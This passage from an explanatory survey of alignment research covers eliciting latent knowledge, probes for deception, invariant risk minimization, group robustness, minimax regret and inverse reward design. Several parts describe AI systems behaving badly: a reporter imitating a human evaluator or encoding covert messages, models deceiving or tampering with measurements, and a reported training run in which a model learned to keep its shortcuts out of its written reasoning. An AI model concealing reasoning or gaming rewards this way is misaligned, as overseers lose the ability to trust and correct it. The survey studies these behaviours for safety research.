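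Most winning proposals tried to repair the sensitivity reward by requiring the answers to be useful. The reporter would earn reward if its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, so random answers would earn little. But the reporter could encode information for the second system in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that nobody can check. Even with fixed answer formats and consistency checks, the reporter may still be able to send a message by making up facts that are only loosely connected to others, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

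Another prize went to a penalty on abrupt changes in answers. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The same thing happens to the diamond on the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator would give almost identical answers, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's activations. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, inserting a "not" would barely change the activations even though it describes a very different situation, so honest answers would also change abruptly.

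### Must translation be more complex than imitation?

Nearly all these counterexamples assume that direct translation can be more complex or slower than human simulation. One argument against this assumption is that if the predictor's knowledge consists of facts it uses to improve its predictions, a reporter only has to extract what the predictor has already computed. The reporter's complexity should then be at most about that of the predictor plus that of a human model. But the invented numbers above are well within this limit, and the penalty still favors the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. The limit therefore shows that honest reporting need not be much more complex than prediction, but not that a penalty would select it.

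The limit may also fail for some questions. A predictor could represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter would have to compute that itself. And once a screen covers the camera, events behind the screen may no longer affect the footage, so representing them might not improve the predictor's predictions.

As more AI systems help people label the data, the human simulator has to reproduce the judgement of people working with all those systems. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this could make the simulator too slow or too complex to beat the translator, or could even make its answers right. But it wanted an argument that this must happen, and nobody had supplied one.

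One proposal tries to avoid the comparison by training a series of reporters. The first reporter works with a weak predictor, for which honest translation is probably the simplest method. Each later reporter works with a slightly stronger predictor and is penalized only for how much it differs from the previous reporter. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because switching would require a larger update.

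This works only if predictors change gradually. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on or off, a predictor could work square by square or track "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no halfway point between these methods. When a predictor starts tracking gliders, the reporter needs a new dictionary for them, and adding a human simulator for that part alone could be a smaller change than adding the dictionary. The reporter might then be honest about some facts and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

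### Possible failures and likely failures

A counterexample of this kind shows that a training objective does not rule out a dishonest reporter, but not how likely a real network is to become one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would stay honest on hard ones, since translating what the predictor represents may be the most natural way to answer. The contest rules also state that situations like those in the counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

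The main theorem of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a similar scope. It covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents with optimal training performance may produce one that imitates the evaluator. Actual training is not indifferent. Gradient descent favours some solutions over others, and a penalty on internal structure is an attempt to make it favour honest ones. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it does not apply to these penalties. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the ambiguity between honesty and imitation remains even without the mismatched concepts that make the vault so difficult.

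### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have tested real networks by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, much as the reporter reads the predictor's. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the models had learned to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. With all seven probing methods, probes trained on Alice's easy questions reported the truth on Bob's harder ones, where the model's own answers were wrong.

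The training labels did not guarantee that outcome. On Alice's questions the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so the labels fit a probe for either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), in its review of this work, says that probes on the middle layers usually give the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes give the answer the model is about to output. The penalty on late results rests on a similar idea, that the truth tends to be available before the answer intended for the listener. The researcher chooses the layer, and could not tell from the labels alone which one to use.

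Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalize reasonably well from limited supervision, and presents them as a promising way to elicit latent knowledge. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2025 experiment in which probes were trained on models told to deceive, then applied to models that deceived without instruction. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. The same paper also cites work in which rewarding a model for deception made probes less reliable.

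One older experiment came close to producing the human simulator. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a probe trained to detect evidence that a model's predicted measurements were fake. The probe worked reasonably well on several versions of a dataset but broke down on one where the evidence was obvious. The suggested explanation is that the model already represented whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, and the probe learned this instead of whether tampering had occurred. Training the whole model to predict the evidence worked much better, with some variants scoring 0.9 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the way a model represents its situation can determine which rule a probe learns from the same labels.

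In all these tests, researchers must know the right answers to grade a probe, so somebody must already understand the questions. The experiments are good evidence that present models often represent truths they don't output, but weaker evidence about a predictor that uses concepts people lack.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) works on a model's answers instead of its activations. It trains a language model on judgements from several levels of oversight quality, with the level given as part of the input, and in deployment prompts it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in the contest and objected that the simplest way to fit such data is to learn how each level of judgement was produced. None of the training data comes from an "ideal" level, so the model's behaviour when asked for it would again depend on inductive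 bias.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

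If those features track the number of shortcuts, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

A model could avoid this penalty by taking no shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning, but only the second let it keep the extra reward. The run therefore gave the model a stronger incentive to conceal than the vault example does, where the two reporters earn the same score. The penalty also applied to text that the model wrote, not to the internal computation that the Alignment Research Center's proposals target, so the result is weak evidence about whether those proposals would work.

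## Invariance penalties and worst-case objectives

A penalty that only breaks ties can't help when an unwanted rule gets a better training score than the intended one, as relying on surgical ink did in the skin-lesion example. The designer then needs an objective that gives the intended rule the better score. Such an objective can favour relations that hold in several separate sets of training data, or score a model by its worst result instead of its average.

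### Relations that hold in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a network trained to classify photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can do well using only the landscape. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass then varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Researchers usually shuffle such data together, which discards this information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead keeps the data in separate "environments", sets of examples collected under different conditions, and searches for features on which the same final prediction rule is best in every environment.

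Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two features, one a cause of the label and the other an effect of it. The label y is x1 plus noise, and x2 is y plus a little more noise. Both x1 and the first noise term have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in x2 always has variance 1. The best linear predictor in each environment has these weights:

w1 = 1/(σ² + 1) and w2 = σ²/(σ² + 1)

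The best weights on x1 and x2 are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies almost entirely on x2 and fails badly if something disturbs x2 in deployment. If a model uses only x1, its best weight is exactly 1 in both environments.

The practical version of IRM turns this idea into a penalty. If R_e(f) is the average loss of model f in environment e, training minimizes

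Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ·(d/dw R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The derivative is zero if no small rescaling of the output would lower the loss in that environment. In the example, the derivative for the prediction w1·x1 + w2·x2 is zero when

σ²·(w1² + 2·w1·w2 + 2·w2² − w1 − 2·w2) + w2² = 0

This can hold for both values of σ² only if w2 is 0, and w1 must then be 0 or 1. The loss term rules out w1 = 0, because always predicting 0 has twice the error of copying x1. With a large enough λ, training therefore settles close to copying x1, even though doing so gives a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, compared with about 1 for a model that uses x2.

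The penalty works here because the two features sometimes disagree and the strength of their relation to the label changes between environments. If x1 and x2 always equaled the label, as in the earlier two-feature model, every model with w1 + w2 = 1 would have zero loss and zero penalty in both environments, so IRM would not favor one over another.

The best-known test of IRM uses images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but is usually wrong in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the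 training environments and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network given only greyscale images.

### How many environments does it take?

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed when the IRM objective selects the stable features. In the paper's model, some features keep a fixed relation to the label, while d others, called environmental features, have a relation that changes between environments. In the linear case, the best solution under IRM ignores the environmental features only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, the solution uses some environmental features, however many examples each environment provides.

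The reason is that several unstable features can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose that, among examples with a positive label, two environmental features average 1 and 2 in the first environment and 2 and 1 in the second. Negative examples have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the noise is equal throughout. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both. The IRM penalty therefore doesn't rule out the sum, and using it lowers the loss. In a third environment where the averages are −1 and −2, the sum predicts the wrong label. Each training environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, so ruling out every combination takes more than d environments. The coloured digits have one environmental feature and two training environments, whereas ordinary photographs might have thousands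 of such features.

For non-linear models, adding training environments may not help unless they cover nearly the whole range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and uses every feature elsewhere. With 320 environmental features, it can match the intended predictor on all but about one in 20,000 training inputs and have a tiny penalty. In a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly every answer wrong. This proves that a good IRM score does not rule out such a model, though not that gradient descent would find one. A network's inductive bias may well favour using the same features everywhere, but then the good behaviour on distant inputs would be due to that bias rather than the penalty.

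The penalty used in practice is also weaker than the idea behind it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the penalty fails on some variants of the coloured-digits task, most clearly when colour is the stable feature and the digit's shape is not.

### The comparison with ordinary training

IRM's result on coloured digits depended on careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a penalty weight of about 91,257 and 190 warm-up steps, chosen by a random search over 50 trials. Such a search needs a criterion for picking the best trial. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original IRM paper, showed how much the results depend on that criterion. They held out each of the three coloured-digit environments in turn and averaged the held-out accuracies.

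| Basis for choosing the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on each training environment when left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on the test environment itself | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a large advantage only when the researchers could use the test environment to choose settings. This is probably because a model that uses colour scores best on images from the training environments, so choosing settings by that score favours ones that give the penalty little effect. A developer who could measure accuracy in the deployment environment would already have the missing information.

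Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets. When they chose settings using the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training and 66.0% for IRM. None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. The comparison is not entirely fair to IRM, because in six of the datasets the environments differ in how the images look, such as photographs and cartoons, but probably not in which label is right for a given image. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well when people label images consistently. Still, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every such method assumes a particular kind of stability across environments, an assumption nobody can test before seeing the new environment.

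Later comparisons have mostly found similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of ordinary training on pooled data a persistent puzzle and cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version beat all recent methods on the same benchmark. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains, but their results are more uneven than that. The best method scored 78.2% on diagnosing motor faults, against 69.9% for ordinary training, while the gap on judging sentiment was one point. A method that did very well at recognizing actions in kitchens came last on motor faults. Networks trained directly on the target motor data scored 99.9%, so the best method closed less than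 a third of the gap between ordinary training and that score.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) notes that models pretrained on web-scale data have probably seen most of the "new" environments in existing benchmarks, and warns that forcing invariance on such models could erase useful features. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that a label carries too little information to reveal which relation a classifier used. It proposes asking a language model the same question in several contexts, such as under different personas or in different languages, and then asking it what its answers have in common. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) instead adapts the training penalty to language models that learn to reason from another model's outputs.

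A poorly designed invariance penalty can push a language model to get worse in contexts where feedback is reliable. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a context a with reliable feedback and a context o with noisy feedback, and a common relative of IRM that penalizes the variance of the losses, ¼(R_a − R_o)². Suppose the loss is 0.1 in the reliable context and 0.5 in the noisy one, and the penalty's weight is 10. The average loss plus the penalty is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the loss in the reliable context rises to 0.2, the total falls to 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575. The proposed remedy treats the reliable context's loss as a fixed reference within the penalty, so that the penalty itself can no longer push that loss up.

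### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Designers sometimes know which misleading feature to worry about and have at least a few training examples where it misleads. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, placed photographs of waterbirds mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land. Bird type and background together give four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Ordinary training gives that group about 1% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses:

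min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average loss in group g for a model with weights θ. A mixture of groups never has a higher loss than its worst group, so a small worst-group loss guarantees a small loss however the groups' proportions change in deployment. This bound doesn't include the factor M from the earlier bound for ordinary training. But the guarantee requires a low loss on new examples from every group, and training measures the loss only on the training examples.

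A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which makes all the group losses zero, along with their maximum and their average. The ordinary and worst-case objectives then have the same best models, and inductive bias again determines which of these training finds. A network might classify most birds by background and memorize the 56 exceptions, which would not help it classify a new waterbird on land.

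Sagawa and colleagues saw this failure most clearly when classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the rare group. Both objectives gave at least 99.9% accuracy on every group in training but 41.1% on the worst group in the test. The researchers then made the squared-weight penalty much stronger, up to 10,000 times its usual strength, or stopped training early. In the third task in the table, judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the misleading feature is the presence of words such as "never", which usually signal a contradiction.

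| Task and regularization | Worst-group test accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Hair colour, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Birds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Birds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Sentence pairs, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
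| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Strong regularization prevents the network from fitting every training example, so some errors remain. Ordinary training concentrates them in the rare group, because errors there hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty, its training accuracy on the worst hair-colour group was only 40.4%, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Group DRO's average test accuracy on hair colour fell only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.5%. Neither regularization nor the worst-case objective was enough alone for this task, and regularization alone reduced accuracy on the worst group.

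The bird task is a partial exception, because group DRO helped there even with standard regularization. This may be because gradient descent can reach different models under two objectives even when the same models are best for both. The type of regularization also matters. Stopping early helped the language model used for the sentence pairs, but strengthening the weight penalty did not.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it covers only the groups in the data. If the data had contained no waterbirds on land, the maximum could not have included their loss. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related criticism of worst-case training across environments. Under mild conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In their numerical example, such a solution still relies heavily on x2. It works for values of σ between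 those seen in training, but not for every new environment. This may help explain why group DRO averaged only 65.5% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, where the test environment was always new.

### Regret and distinguishing levels

In reinforcement learning, a program can often generate new situations, so the worst case doesn't have to come from a fixed list of groups. But the lowest reward is a poor guide to which situations matter. If training maximized the lowest return over all mazes, every agent would score zero, because some mazes have walls that make the cheese unreachable. An agent that ignores cheese would therefore score as well as one that seeks it.

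Regret avoids this by comparing an agent with the best it could have done. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ, where a level is one particular situation, such as a maze layout. Then

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Every policy has zero regret in the blocked maze, but an agent that walks past the cheese in a solvable maze has high regret. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. An adversary, usually another part of the training program, chooses the levels.

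*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses what this changes when a proxy goal is available. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are assumed to be non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

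The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return but in practice stops within ε of the optimum. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the optimum in training, pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best deployment return by more than β·C. The proof is that a proxy-seeking policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most α.

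By the second theorem, any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has a deployment return within ε of the best possible. The adversary can choose any distribution of levels, including the one that occurs in deployment, so regret in deployment can't exceed the maximum. Because policies can observe which level they are in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum is zero.

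Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the optimum. A pure proxy-seeker can meet this threshold because it loses at most 0.01 on average. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.5, the proxy-seeker loses more than 0.5, while a policy within 0.02 of minimax regret loses at most 0.02 there.

The second margin of 0.02 is harder to reach than the first, however, because it applies to the hardest levels the adversary can choose, while the first applies to an average in which distinguishing levels hardly count. If distinguishing levels are 100 times as common in deployment but otherwise similar, the earlier M-fold bound gives ordinary training the same guarantee once it comes within 0.0002 of the optimum. Minimax regret removes the need for such precision on common levels by concentrating training on the rare ones. The paper also proves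 a converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels must be within ε of minimax regret.

An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee gradually. If it always comes within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η. Hidden information can be a bigger problem. If two levels look identical but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, no policy can have a maximum regret below 0.5 across the pair. A policy could then lose 0.5 in unrelated, fully visible levels without raising its maximum, so the objective would not favor improving there. The paper suggests that a refined rule, which then reduces regret in the remaining levels, could address this.

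### Results in grid worlds

The same paper tests the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in the second, it is usually on a dish. In the third, most training levels have three keys and ten chests, but the distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

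With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in the corner and key mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. The coin game discussed earlier needed at most 2%, so the threshold depends on the task.

The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. One, prioritized level replay, stores up to 4,096 levels on which the agent's regret seems highest and trains on those. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the corner maze, both methods led agents to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret calculated by a program that solved each maze, performed well in all three tasks at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested.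 Training with the regret-based methods took nearly twice as long as with the ordinary one.

Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple settings. The more realistic version estimates the best possible return in a level from the highest return achieved there so far in training. In the key-and-chest maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely earn a high return by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate was probably too low in the levels that mattered. That would have made the agent's regret there look small and led the adversary to select other levels. Even some successful agents missed the cheese in a few places when the researchers moved it through 122 positions in one maze.

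### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can produce. Prioritized replay cannot store a distinguishing level that never occurs, and it failed when training included none. ACCEL had the same limit in the main experiments, where its edits changed walls and starting positions but could not move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL could prevent the failure even though none of the original training levels were distinguishing. Someone had to build a generator that could move the cheese, but no one had to name the proxy goal. For a model deployed in the real world, a rival rule might depend on something no simulator varies, or on a sign that the situation is simulated.

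The adversary must also recognize high regret when it finds it. The paper suggests that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries, so the method could improve as the danger grows. The experiments support this only in part. ACCEL's greater flexibility helped when regret was calculated exactly but hurt when the estimate was biased. Nobody can calculate the best possible return for a task such as writing a research plan, and a system's best attempt so far may be a poor substitute.

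Finally, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. The researchers assume this but acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in rare cases, and they suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain there. Searching for high regret could make such errors more harmful. Suppose that in some levels of the vault example from the previous section, the diamond is hard to protect but easy to replace with a fake that earns full reward. A policy that tries to protect the diamond would have high regret in those levels, so the adversary would select them repeatedly, and training would push the policy towards using the fake.

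## Examples that separate the intended rule from its rivals

Regret-based training worked only when its program could generate levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions. Such a level is a distinguishing example, an input or situation on which the intended rule and a rival rule give different results. Designers can also write distinguishing examples by hand, use a model to search for them, or wait until they come up in deployment and have the system ask a person what to do.

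### Why a few examples can do more than millions

Suppose a rival rule disagrees with the intended rule on a share p of training inputs. The chance that n random examples contain no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, this is about 37% for 1,000 examples and 0.005% for 10,000. If p is zero, it is 100% for any n, so more data of the same kind cannot separate the two rules. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of the coin game, none of which separated "get the coin" from "go to the end".

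One example on which the rules disagree can rule out a rival that all those levels did not. If each new example rules out half of the remaining rivals, 20 examples are enough to rule out a million. But a neural network can express far more than a million rules, and by Ebtekar and colleagues' count, labelling one input leaves every output equally possible on unseen inputs. A few examples can therefore be enough only if the learner's inductive bias already favours a small number of rules.

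This bias helps in the coin game. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, and it then went for coins anywhere. The rule "get the coin if it is in the rightmost 20%, otherwise run to the end" would have fitted the training levels just as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference, while the maze with the cheese needed much more variety. So the number of examples needed depends on the task and the learner, and nobody can determine it from the objective.

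A large network can also keep the rival rule and memorize a distinguishing example as an exception, as with the rare waterbirds on land.

### Editing only what matters

Designers who know which feature should matter can change that feature in an example and leave the rest alone. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The edited reviews therefore usually kept their original genre, which had helped to predict sentiment in the original data.

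In a two-feature version, x1 is the sentiment of the wording and x2 is the genre. The label is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The original review (1, 1) has label 1, and its edited copy (−1, 1) has label −1. To fit both, a linear model needs w1 + w2 = 1 and −w1 + w2 = −1, so w1 = 1 and w2 = 0.

The table gives the accuracy of a small network that Kaushik and colleagues trained from scratch to classify sentiment.

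| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The small gain on original reviews may come from doubling the data, but the 36-point gain on edited reviews is much too large for that. BERT, already trained on a great deal of other text, was more resilient on this task. But on another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it lost more than 30 points when workers had edited the first sentence. That task has a well-known shortcut: a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair classified 69% of pairs correctly, even though there are three possible labels. When such a network trained on the original and edited pairs together, it did hardly better than guessing, so the edits had removed most of the shortcut.

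Each review took a worker about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the whole study cost $10,778. A bigger problem than cost is that editors may change only some of the features that matter. Suppose a review expresses its opinion in both adjectives and a star rating, but the editor changes only the adjectives. The label flips while the rating stays the same, so a linear model that fits the pair gives the rating no weight. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses these incomplete edits and finds the problem in real edited data. When two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average, so using several editors per review might help, though it would cost more.

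### Training several rules and choosing between them

Editing depends on someone knowing the intended feature and being able to change it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, have a network look for the ambiguity instead. Their method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a set of unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which is a separate classifier. In the first stage, training minimizes

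Σ L(f_i) + λ₁·Σ I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂·Σ R(f_i)

L is head i's loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when the predictions are independent. R stops a head from giving nearly every new input the same label.

Rewarding disagreement would work less well than rewarding independence, because a head could copy another head's rule and output the opposite answer on every new input. The two heads would then disagree completely while using the same features. Independent predictions are more likely to come from different features. Suppose the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand, while the unlabelled photographs show every combination of animal and background. The rules "classify by animal" and "classify by background" then both fit the training labels and give independent predictions on the unlabelled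 photographs.

In the second stage, a person labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the head that is most accurate on those labels is selected. A single photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest looking at which part of an image each head relies on, which requires no new labels but does need a person who knows which part should matter.

In one version of the bird task, the labelled data had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two with the same procedure raised this only to 36.0%. Retraining with a new seed had mostly produced the same rule twice. With four labels from the new distribution, DivDis also did better than two methods that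 trained on 128 such labels. This makes sense because choosing between two finished rules takes very little information, and the model cannot memorize the labels as exceptions.

DivDis did less well at classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs. When the researchers used group labels to choose the settings, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. When they chose the settings without group labels, DivDis still reached 55.0%, while the competitor fell to 40.6%. One possible reason is that DivDis uses a penalty that favours independent predictions, but hair colour and gender are correlated in these photographs. If the two correct rules are correlated on the unlabelled inputs, the penalty pushes the heads away from them.

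The unlabelled data also determine which ambiguities the method can find. If they contain no cows away from grass, nothing encourages the heads to separate animal from background. And with many possible features, one head might use lighting and the other camera angle, so a person would have to choose between two rules that both ignore the animal. More heads would make this less likely, but telling them apart would require more labels.

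### Concept extrapolation in the coin game

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to reward functions. They call it concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in training to situations where its old definition no longer settles what counts. Their agent first trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. Their algorithm used these recordings and the earlier rewards to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person looked at an image typical of each and chose the coin function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with random coins, with that function as its reward.

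| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent rewarded by the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent rewarded by the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

Each trained agent played 50,000 new levels. The policy in the first row can't see coins but still gets more than half of them, because many lie on the way to the end. The standard agent did less than four points better, possibly because it avoided monsters and pits. Using the person's choice, a single bit of information, improved the result by about six points over the agent that pursued both candidates. In one level, the new agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent had run past.

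These results support the method but not the claim in the paper's subtitle that goal misgeneralization is solved. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check or extend. The agent also needed recordings from levels where the coin had moved, plus further training in such levels, so it had to act in the new environment before it had learned the right goal, which is safe in a video game but may not be elsewhere.

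### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and infer which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write it for those situations. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The real world also contains lava, which her reward does not penalize because she never thought about it.

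The method scores a route by counting its features, such as steps on grass, and multiplying each count by a weight. Let v be the weights the designer wrote, w the true weights and M the training environment. The probability that she would write v is

P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ_v)

where φ_v is the average feature counts of a robot that pursues v in M. A written reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour in M that is good by the true weights. The number β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

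P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ_v) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) adds up exp(β · w·φ_u) over every reward u that she might have written.

For simplicity, suppose she could have written only two rewards. One sends the robot over one patch of grass, the other over five, and she chose the first. With β = 1, the probability of this choice is about 98% if grass is worth −1 and about 2% if it is worth +1, so her choice is strong evidence that she dislikes grass. The training map has no lava, so neither reward sends the robot over any. Considering lava alone, the probability of her choice is 50% whether lava is worth −10, 0 or +10. Her choice therefore leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged, unless the prior links lava to other terrain.

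The robot's route depends on how it plans under this uncertainty. Suppose each step has a reward of −0.1, a direct route takes ten steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes 14 steps and avoids the lava. If −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely rewards for each lava square, the direct route has an average value of −1 and the detour −1.4, so a robot that maximizes the average walks through the lava. This is the same as planning with the average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample probable true rewards and choose the route whose worst value across the sample is highest. The worst value is −21 for the direct route and −1.4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

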